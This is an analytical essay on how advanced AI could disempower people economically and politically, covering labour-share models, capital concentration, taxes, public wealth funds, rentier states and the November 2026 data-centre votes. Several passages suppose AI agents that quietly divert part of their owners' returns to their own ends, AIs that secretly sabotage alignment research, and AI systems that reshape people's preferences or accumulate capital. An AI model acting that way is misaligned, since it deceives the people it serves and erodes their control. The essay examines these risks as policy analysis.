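| After, untaxed, with AI agents that divert half of what they handle | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Automation more than doubles the large owner's weight and cuts the weight of the other nine by more than half, although people still direct every unit. A heavy tax nearly restores the original split. Humanity as a whole loses influence only in the last row, because agents there handle everyone's money and misuse half of it.

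Davidson argues that even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the proceeds. He also doubts that AI workers could save much. Suppose an AI system earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Running another copy is profitable, so copies multiply until competition brings the wage down towards $1. Nearly all the systems' earnings then go on running costs, leaving little to invest.

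A critic replied that by this reasoning no company could grow, since competition pushes revenue down towards costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build lasting advantages, and AI systems might do the same. The critic added that monkeys would be wrong to feel safe from humans merely because humans might multiply until they were all poor. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy exists to serve monkeys, whereas AI workers would be serving people with money. His argument is stronger than the critic's as long as people keep their money and really decide how to spend it.

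Kulveit, responding to Davidson, doubted that people could rely on their capital, because they would have to own the right assets during a radical change in technology. English landowners started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on the state that enforces them.

Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today, when every owner already relies on the state. A commenter answering for Kulveit pointed out that workers who lose their savings can go on earning, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Davidson proposes that the state give everyone investments, paid for by taxes on AI, and forbid them to spend more than the returns. People would then have an income that the state would not have to renew every year. But a later government could repeal the law or seize the investments.

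Redistribution could therefore solve the income problem, but only if governments keep responding to citizens whose work they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

### Whether AI systems would become the owners

Davidson also finds no reason why competition would make AI systems owners. A person can compete just as hard by telling an AI system to earn as much as possible, never checking its work, and keeping the profits. This seems right, because competition explains why firms would hand over decisions but not why they would hand over assets. AI systems might still acquire property through political choices, if people sympathised with them and gave them legal rights, or if the law allowed companies with no human owners.

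The best reply is that people could remain owners in name but lose control. Kulveit pointed to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects British taxes in the king's name although the king has long had almost no say over them. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The example shows that owners can lose control, but not that they would lose it without a fight. A more peaceful example is ordinary savers, many of whom own shares through pension funds whose managers cast the votes.

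Davidson himself names the most plausible way for this to happen with AI, which is through agents that make decisions on people's behalf but represent their interests badly. People might use such agents knowingly. Suppose an obedient agent earns its owner 5% a year, while a more capable one earns 12% but diverts 4 percentage points to ends of its own. The owner is better off with the capable agent, which leaves them 8%. Owners who refuse to use it fall behind and may be outbid for land by those who accept. If everyone switches, a third of all returns go to ends that no person chose, although every owner decided sensibly. In Davidson's more extreme version, the agents divert over 99%.

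He doubts that agents would stay in this halfway state for long. People could assign alignment research to millions of AIs that think more than a hundred times as fast as humans. If these AIs were fairly well aligned, they would probably make progress, which would make the next systems better at alignment research. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be a conventional AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of influence.

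There are two good answers to this. Alignment may get harder as AI systems and their tasks become more complex, so researchers might never catch up. Or they might find a solution that makes the agents slower or more expensive. One co-author of the 2025 paper expects such a trade-off, with competition preventing firms from using a solution that already exists. The example above describes a similar situation, since the obedient agent was available all along.

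### A few powerful people, or nobody

Davidson finds the most convincing outcome to be one in which power collects in a few capital owners, executives and officials. He agrees that states would have less reason to care about citizens whose labour had no economic value, but he doesn't see how the leaders would lose their power as well. There are few leading AI companies and countries. If alignment were solved, the dozens of people in charge could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reasons to reach an agreement before they lost control. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

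Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, because the person nominally in charge of a state or corporation often serves it more than directs it. AI systems built for a government would probably serve the government as an institution, and officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems obeyed the president personally instead, a republic would have become a dictatorship, which the rest of the state and the citizens would resist. Davidson asked why leaders who saw they were losing power wouldn't change the systems' goals. Nobody in the exchange answered in detail, and this gap is the weakest part of the case that everyone would lose power.

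Another co-author suggested that leaders might give up power knowingly. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI system act freely afterwards. Rivals might then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even if good advice were available, it wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since political leaders often appoint bad advisers and listen to them.

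For most people, it matters less than the debate suggests whether a few owners keep control of their machines or lose it. An economy controlled by a few thousand people would respond to the preferences of only a very small part of the population. Americans outside the richest tenth still account for about half of consumer spending, even by the estimate that gives the rich the most weight. If their share fell to a few per cent, the economy would be much less responsive to people in general, whether or not the owners kept control.

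Davidson also warns against treating every decision handed to AI as a loss. Human officials can be selfish or incompetent, and well-aligned AI might carry out people's wishes better than they do. If everyone had an AI system to represent their political interests, people who now lack the time or expertise to follow a government's decisions could influence more of them. On this view, AI could make governments more responsive than they have ever been.

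### Which steps need misaligned AI

Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit said his scenario can happen even when an AI system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agreed that it would not happen if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. A system can easily be aligned in the narrower sense but not the broader one, as with the agent that sends waste downstream because its owner wants lower costs.

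If alignment means serving the owner or operator faithfully, the steps divide as follows.

| Step | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|
| Firms replace workers and the labour share collapses | No |
| People without much capital lose their share of spending | No, though transfers could prevent it |
| Governments depend less on taxpayers, soldiers and officials | No |
| Power collects in large owners and senior officials | No |
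| Poor people cannot afford necessities | No, if richer people outbid them and the state doesn't help |
| A large part of spending follows no person's wishes | Yes, unless people choose to give AI systems property |
| Owners and leaders lose control too | Probably, though they might give it up knowingly or be unable to control their own institutions |

The steps that would hurt most people therefore require only capable, obedient machines and a state that fails to share the proceeds. But the scenario is an existential risk because humanity as a whole would lose influence, and that mostly requires misaligned AI.

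The changes that could happen without misalignment would also make any misalignment more dangerous. Commenters on Davidson's essay observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this partly to those governments' need for workers. People whose work is useful have some protection against rulers who don't care about them, and may have similar protection against misaligned AI systems.

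### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. In real societies, people also organise against changes they dislike, and sometimes slow or redirect them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on how studios could use AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

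Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger social protection, might absorb job losses with less conflict than the United States, and the Chinese government could control both the spread of AI and the public debate about it. If enough people believe predictions of disaster and act on them, they may prevent it. He calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to change how AI develops.

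Kulveit and colleagues mention resistance mostly to explain why it would fail. They argue that firms and countries that hold back fall behind those that don't, and that an automated security force could put down a revolt. Jedlička's examples don't settle whether resistance would work. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may come out of it stronger. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt began. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed them, whereas in that scenario employers no longer need anyone.

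### The November 2026 votes on data centres

Americans recently tested how far voters can obstruct the growth of AI. On 3 November 2026, ballots in ten states included 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to the CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters took the restrictive side in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, five towns banned all data centres and four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

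About 77% of voters opposed data centre development, and citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, pollution, noise and water use. The issue also affected elections for higher office. Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

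These results count against any version of the scenario in which the public stays passive. Some of the richest companies in the world wanted to build, and residents with much less money stopped them in one town after another. The local governments were responsive by the counterfactual test, because the rules changed when voters' wishes did. Not every vote changed the rules, though. Several of the measures in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory, so officials could ignore the result.

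The industry has hardly slowed. Three days before the vote, Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, reported that American localities had passed more than 300 moratoriums, including 173 in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the industry might add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, with construction of nearly half of it well advanced. An order by New York's governor that paused permits for larger facilities had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt, or about 2% of that amount. These figures predate the November measures, which could lead to stricter state laws, so the eventual effect may be larger.

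When one town rejects a data centre, the company can often build it in another. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) argues that data centres have so far gone to places where people can't refuse them. Local votes can therefore change who lives next to a data centre without much changing how many there are. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect national restrictions on AI to have little effect if other countries don't adopt them.

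Many voters who oppose data centres also help to pay for them as customers. About three in four voters in an Associated Press survey opposed a new data centre in their own community. In the same month, the software company Adobe forecast that visits to American shopping sites from AI services would rise 159% on Thanksgiving Day compared with a year earlier. These positions are consistent, since people can enjoy a service without wanting to live beside the building that provides it.

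The votes are weaker evidence about what would happen later in the scenario. The residents who won in November still had jobs and paid taxes, and their governments needed their work and their money. They were also voting on buildings, which need permission from a local council. None of the measures limited what firms could use AI for, and a company in Ohio can replace its staff with AI systems that run on computers in Texas.

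## Full automation and who would own the capital

If AI systems replaced workers throughout the economy, a household's purchasing power would depend on what its work could still earn and how much capital it owned.

### What a worker earns when computers can do any job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting the rest of the economy. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth even as computing power increased. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and may keep some supplementary work to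 themselves.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers no longer make each other more productive, so a worker is worth exactly the computing that he or she saves. If renting enough computing to do a job costs $30 an hour, no employer will pay a person $31 to do it. Supplementary work pays even less than the cost of automating it, since firms would automate it otherwise.

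The labour share in this economy is H/(Q + H). When computers can do as much as the workforce, the share is a half. If computing grows 99-fold from there, the share falls to 1%, even though no one's wage has been cut. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, computing power would have to double between 16 and 23 times from its 2023 level to match 8 billion people. AI may need much less computing than a brain does for the same work, in which case the labour share would fall sooner.

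Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before automation. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so as a group they would not have to accept less. The proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If the workers in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo expects AI to make both more plentiful, and points out that wages and rents together would still rise. Landowners would benefit from higher rents, but a tenant farmer could lose more in rent than he gained from cheaper machines.

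Some workers would earn less even if total wages rose. People with a scarce skill earn a premium while machines cannot replace them. If AI suddenly learns the last task that needs this skill, their pay drops to the cost of the computing needed to do that task.

### How piling up capital changes the shares

How income shares change as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. Economists often use a production function in which σ is constant, as do Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. With only capital K and labour L, it is

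Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)L^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

and α is the weight on capital. If competition pays capital and labour what an extra unit of each adds to output, the capital share is α(K/Y)^θ and the labour share is (1 − α)(L/Y)^θ. Dividing the first by the second gives

capital share / labour share = [α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^θ

Suppose the capital share starts at 40%, so the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold. The ratio changes by a factor of 100^θ. With σ at 0.5, θ is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.0067 and the capital share to about 0.7%. With σ at 2, θ is 0.5, so the ratio rises tenfold to 6.7 and the capital share to about 87%. The same function gives output and wages relative to their starting levels.

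| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wage per worker | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 0.03 times |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 87% | 21 times | 4.6 times | 46 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements, and owners as a group lose by accumulating capital. A carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so extra hammers become nearly worthless and carpenters become more valuable. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, because extra machines can do the carpenter's work as well as help with it. Workers in the bottom row earn 4.6 times as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of income has fallen from 60% to 13%.

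Most economists think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has so far been below 1. If AI can use tools and build more machines without human help, past estimates will be of little use for predicting the future, because firms could not replace workers in this way when researchers collected the data.

### Who owns the capital

In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, except when wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past, because the capital that the rich accumulated drove down returns and raised wages. Trammell and Patel think full automation would remove this check on inequality, and they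 expect Piketty's account to become true.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital became equally productive, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

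Trammell and Patel expect American inequality to go beyond 0.75, because people who aren't rich mostly hold the wrong kind of capital. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does nothing to help make robots or computer chips. Its value comes largely from being near other people and their jobs. Company shares should gain far more from automation, and in 2023 American households owned them in these proportions:

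| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If all income came from capital and people owned it in the same proportions, the poorer nine-tenths of Americans would have 7% of purchasing power, compared with about half of consumer spending now. An average household in the top 1% would have 2,700 times the purchasing power of an average household in the poorer half. The loss would be large even if some income still came from wages. If everyone earned the same wage and capital received 87% of income, as in the last row of the elasticity table, the poorer nine-tenths would have about 18% of income, compared with 57% if capital received 40%.

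These households could still choose their groceries, but owners would decide how much of the economy went into medicines, private islands or more data centres. Owners who reinvested most of their income would shape production by choosing which machines to build, even if they bought no consumer goods.

### Why the gap would keep growing

Inequality in capital ownership would compound. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn 10% a year on it. One reinvests 80% of the return and the other 40%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year. After 50 years the first family is nearly seven times as rich as the second. If the first family also earns 12% because it can get into better investments, while the second earns 8%, it ends up about 20 times as rich. Today the second family could catch up by working, but under full automation its wages would be too low to make a difference.

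The rich tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments did better than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, apparently because they could hire better managers and buy a wider range of assets. Small investors also miss the early growth of private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Founders of new companies have regularly displaced old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines do the inventing and managing, because the gains will then go to whoever already owns the machines.

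Poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones for a similar reason. A poor country now has many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and techniques can raise their output quickly. If machines need no workers, a machine in a poor country produces no more than the same machine in a rich one. A country with a tenth as much capital per person would continue to have about a tenth of the income per person. Natural resources could help some countries, but they bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. A Nigerian's preferences already count for much less in world markets than an American's, and the main process narrowing this gap would end.

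### Whether the labour share would really fall to zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines replace labour perfectly, that would require capital to grow faster than labour forever, so owners must always find it worthwhile to build more. Their returns have to cover depreciation plus the 3–5% that he assumes savers want. Fast progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips makes the previous one less valuable. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year, a new machine has to earn about 33% a year. If returns fall below the required level, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

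This is a strong objection to the claim that the labour share must go to zero, and Restrepo avoids it only by assuming that computing power grows without limit. The objection matters less to the question of whose preferences count. If capital received 80% of income, wages were equal and stocks were distributed as they are today, the poorest 90% of Americans would still receive only about 24% of income.

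Accumulation could also stall if it destroyed the wages that help pay for it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), Edhan and Hellman ask when the owners of capital and AI can finance further automation without workers' savings. Suppose owners earn 50 units and save 40% of them, workers earn another 50 and save 10%, and continued automation needs 24 units of investment. Owners save only 20, so they need 4 of the 5 units that workers save. If automation shifts 10 units of income from workers to owners, owners save 24 and can fund the investment alone. Edhan and Hellman call this point "breakaway", and show that automation can bring it closer even while reducing total output, because owners save a larger share of their income than workers do. After breakaway, workers would have lost influence as savers as well as producers.

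In the same model, total labour income can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises, so the average wage is a poor warning sign. If 90 of 100 equally paid workers lose their jobs and the other 10 get a 50% rise, the average wage goes up by half but total labour income falls by 85%.

### Work that people want other people to do

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), expects people to keep paying for human work because a human did it. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and the people who left it found jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson thinks listeners want podcasts from people, flaws included, and that mass-produced AI art will make human art more valuable. He also asks why owning robots would matter if everyone had every material thing they wanted.

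People seem to value human work for its own sake. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described an experiment on this when Patel interviewed him and Trammell in June 2026. People bid real money for an art print that they believed was made either by a person or by AI. They paid much more for the human print when it was the only copy. When told there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, but no less for the AI one. Imas thinks the buyers valued a connection with the artist. On his account, a doctor could keep a job in which AI did everything except talk to the patient.

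But people can want human company very much and still spend only a small part of total income on it. If everyone spends half of their consumption on human services, workers save nothing, and owners reinvest 80% of their income in machines, workers receive about 17% of all income. For the labour share to stay at 60%, three-fifths of all spending, including investment, would have to pay for human work.

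Trammell thinks new products will keep this share down. As people grew richer, they found many new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny part of their money. A Mongolian of 1400 who foresaw that wealth might have expected his descendants to tire of horses and yogurt and spend everything on singers. Trammell also points out that some rich people never seem to run out of uses for capital. They save the most, so over time their tastes come to dominate spending. Imas answered that most people accumulate wealth partly to be admired, and end up spending it. His view fits the industrialists who built libraries, but a handful of exceptions could prove Trammell right if their fortunes lasted after they died.

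Some people would still have more influence than their wages suggest, because they could withhold services that others want from a human. A musician could refuse to play for rich people who want to hear her, for example. Most people would have much less to withhold, and everyone's pay would depend on how much the owners of capital wanted human company.

Thompson's question about abundance concerns welfare more than influence. If robots gave everyone excellent food, housing and medicine, most people might be very happy without owning any robots, but they would have little recourse if the owners later wanted the land or energy for something else.

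### The labour share now

Nothing like this has happened yet, and workers in rich countries still receive about 60% of income. Economists disagree about whether that share has fallen in recent decades or only appears to have fallen because of accounting changes. Trammell and Patel cite figures showing a capital share of up to 44% in American nonfarm business, which is unusually high by historical standards. Rents, market power and accounting rules also affect the labour share, so a change of a few percentage points cannot show whether AI is responsible.

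In the June 2026 interview, Imas said that analysts at the Budget Lab at Yale had found hardly any effect of AI on American employment. Hiring of junior programmers had grown a little more slowly than before, while demand for senior ones had if anything increased. Employment among Americans of prime working age was close to its 2000 record. AI still left important parts of most jobs to people at the time, so these figures are weak evidence about full automation. Even highly automated industries rely on labour further up their supply chains. Only about half the value of American computers and electronics goes to capital when those earlier stages are included.

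High employment in 2026 is consistent with both Thompson's optimism and the pattern Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which wages rise before they collapse. The labour share could even increase while some essential tasks still need people.

### If AI systems consume, persuade or take

Kulveit objects that economists who model full automation usually assume, without noticing, that only people consume, that people's preferences stay much the same, and that property rights hold. Kulveit thinks AI could undermine all three assumptions, and that a model with several such weaknesses may be a poor guide to what will happen.

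If AI systems owned capital and spent it on their own goals, humanity as a whole would lose purchasing power. Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to a country's people whether income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital and their capital grows by 20% a year, while people's capital grows by 5%. After about 34 years, AI systems would own half of all capital, and redistribution among people would divide only the shrinking share that people still owned.

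Trammell and Patel's reasoning makes this more worrying, because they argue that the most patient savers will end up owning the world's wealth, and a machine that consumes nothing would be about as patient as a saver can be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, predicts that AI systems would end up with all the capital if the law let them own any. But the law doesn't have to let them, and as Davidson argued, competition alone gives no reason to put assets in a machine's name.

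AI systems that could change people's preferences would cause trouble even if people owned everything in equal shares. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents, who can often change what she wants just by explaining something or showing her something new. If AI systems could do this to adults, firms might find it cheaper to change what people wanted than to change their products. Goods would then match people's preferences only because firms had changed the preferences to fit the goods. People might need legal protection from some kinds of influence, as children do now, but such laws would be difficult to reconcile with leaving adults free to choose.

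If property rights failed, it would hardly matter who had owned the capital. A share in a company is usually a database entry that has value because a state will enforce the owner's rights. Rulers who no longer needed the owners' cooperation could take everything, so the heirs in Trammell and Patel's account might inherit nothing. The outcome for most people would depend on who controlled the state and its weapons. They could be better off than under secure property rights if a government overrode those rights to share the wealth. Thompson expects ideas about property to change considerably if AI makes goods abundant.

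Trammell and Patel think people could stay powerful enough to prevent expropriation. They argue that even if workers are no longer necessary for production, many people may still be able to do great damage, and a society could find ways to turn that ability into a say in its laws. Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that rulers would want to control or reduce a population with such power. His reply is convincing, because people who are dangerous give rulers a reason to watch and disarm them as well as to bargain with them, whereas people who are useful give rulers a reason to keep them healthy and free to work.

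### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel see a global, progressive tax on capital as almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Such a tax should be easier in one respect than taxes are now, because the state would no longer need to let people keep large rewards for working hard. But capital could leave a country faster. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. The untaxed country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxed one after about a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories could also move to places with no skilled workers, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them might grow too powerful for other countries to punish.

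Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax cannot force people to save. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, capital taxed at 50% must earn 10% before tax. Owners will build fewer machines until it does. As long as machines still make workers more productive, having fewer of them lowers wages, so workers would bear much of the tax.

He is probably right that a heavy tax could hurt wages during the transition, but governments could use the revenue to pay workers more than they lost in wages. His argument also weakens as automation advances. In Restrepo's final state, a wage depends on how much computing it would take to replace the worker, not on how many computers exist, so a tax that slowed capital accumulation would leave wages unchanged. The tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel accept that it would do so more than it would today, because growth would come mainly from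 saving.

A tax on consumption would discourage saving less than a tax on capital would. In a January 2026 addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel wrote that a flat consumption tax would avoid the usual inefficiencies if the revenue were paid back to everyone in equal amounts. But an owner who reinvested everything would pay no tax and would still decide what the economy built. Growiec and colleagues, citing other economists, add that such a tax could fail if AI systems used a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption.

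Some popular alternatives would raise too little. A "token tax" on the use of AI models might work for a while, but Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so abundant that most income goes to the owners of the scarcer computers and robots it runs on. Taxes on land and other natural resources cannot drive investment abroad, but they could draw on only about 5% of income, too little to replace most people's wages. A tax on profits is better suited to sharing the proceeds of automation than to slowing it, because in the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) it does not change firms' incentive to automate.

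### Public wealth funds

Governments could instead own capital on their people's behalf and pay everyone an equal share of the returns. Growiec and colleagues call the general idea universal basic capital. One proposal would make large firms give some of their shares to a public fund, based on their sales in the country, so that they could not avoid contributing by moving their headquarters abroad. Governments would have to prevent people from selling their stakes, because many probably would and ownership would become concentrated again.

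The fund would have to be very large. If all income came from capital, and private owners held the rest of the capital in the same proportions as they hold American stocks today, a fund with 30% of all capital would raise the poorest 90% of people's share of income from 7% to about 32%. The fund would need to own about 53% of all capital for them to keep the half of purchasing power they have now. A 53% tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would have the same effect at first.

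The fund's share of capital would also shrink if the fund paid out all its earnings while private owners reinvested theirs. If private capital grew by 8% a year and the fund's did not grow, a fund that started with 53% of all capital would have less than 20% after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues describe universal basic capital as rising naturally with the capital stock, but this is true only if the fund keeps some of its returns or keeps receiving new shares. A tax on capital income avoids this problem because it takes a fixed proportion of that income however large private fortunes become.

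A fund that invested in today's leading AI companies could lose most of its money if an unknown robotics firm replaced them. Trammell recommends owning a bit of everything, and thinks this is still feasible because privately held firms make up well under a fifth of the market value of larger American companies. An American fund would help Nigerians only if Americans chose to share it. Trammell suggests that poor countries start buying soon, through national funds or subsidies for their citizens.

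Equal payments would let people decide what to consume, but the fund's managers would choose its investments and vote its shares. Because the fund would hold half the capital in the economy, its managers would have enormous influence over what the economy built. Citizens would have a say in those decisions only if they could direct or replace the managers. If AI systems managed the fund, citizens would also need a way to tell whether the systems were following their instructions.

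Mowshowitz argues that in such a rich economy, a very small tax could fund enough redistribution to keep everyone in great comfort. He is probably right if the aim is to prevent absolute disempowerment. But keeping purchasing power as widely spread as it is now would require redistributing about half of all capital income, and the people who would lose the most from this would be the richest in history.

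A fund also takes years to build, so people who lost their jobs suddenly would need cash payments first. Imas prefers ownership to cash in the long run because people who cannot work would otherwise depend on whoever was in office for basic needs. But a later government could seize the fund, as it could the investments that Davidson proposes. Almost every citizen would have a reason to defend the fund, but only through votes and protests, because the state would no longer need their work.

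## Oil-rich states as a test of how governments treat people they do not need

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that advanced AI would put other governments in the same position. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies.

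### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power, by voting or revolting. A state funded by income tax gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make taxpayers more productive. Technology companies give engineers free meals and do their laundry because rivals want to hire them. If AI did the work, this spending would bring in nothing. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

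Governments would then get most of their revenue from companies that make or use AI. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. *The Intelligence Curse* treats a shift towards the oil states' pattern as the sign that the curse is taking hold. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because even an oil state needs some people to run it.

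### When schooling pays for itself

Suppose a ruler cares only about revenue. Another year of school for one child costs c and raises the child's earnings by w a year over a working life of n years. The ruler taxes earnings at a rate t and discounts future money at a rate r. The extra year is worth paying for only if

t × w × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r > c

The left side is the present value of the extra tax. If the child will earn $4,000 more a year for 40 years, the tax rate is 30% and the discount rate is 5%, the ruler collects an extra $1,200 a year, worth about $20,600 today. The ruler therefore profits from funding a school year that costs $10,000. If automation cuts the gain in earnings to $1,000 a year, the extra tax is worth only about $5,100, and the ruler stops paying. The ruler breaks even when the child earns about $1,940 more a year.

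If computing becomes cheap, full automation pushes wages towards zero, because in Restrepo's model even a highly trained worker earns no more than the cost of the computing that would replace her.

Oil revenue does not appear in this condition. A ruler with a billion dollars of oil income still gains $10,600 by schooling the child in the first example, so a purely greedy ruler would pump the oil and also build the school. Rulers of oil states who neglect schools must have other reasons. Some hardly tax earnings at all, which makes t close to zero, perhaps because they hope untaxed people will demand less. Others may fear educated citizens. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that welfare spending in oil states has a lower economic return and can have political effects that rulers don't want.

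The financial incentive to neglect people would be stronger under full automation than it is in oil states, because automation removes the return on schooling. A more realistic condition would add the political value of schooling to the left side. That value is positive if voters reward rulers who build schools, and negative if educated people are more likely to overthrow them. If schooling produced no extra tax revenue, the decision to fund it would depend entirely on politics, and the experience of oil states is useful for understanding those politics.

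### Whether oil makes countries less democratic

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. Controlling for a country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership, extra fuel exports worth 10% of GDP were associated with a democracy score about 0.35 points lower five years later. By this estimate, countries as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points.

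Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the argument about labour, since farming employs many people and most of the export income goes to them or to private traders rather than the state. Oil did less harm in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new oilfield that exported $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

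Much of this evidence comes from comparing one country with another, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect once he controlled for each country's fixed characteristics. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, 8 tended to be less democratic when they had more resource income, 19 tended to be more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

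Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and identified two problems. First, many countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, so an oil state that became slightly more democratic might have become much more so without oil. Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparisons could not detect this because they left out countries without oil. Second, for most of the period, governments did not receive the oil money. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the industry or renegotiated its contracts. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, these seizures raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

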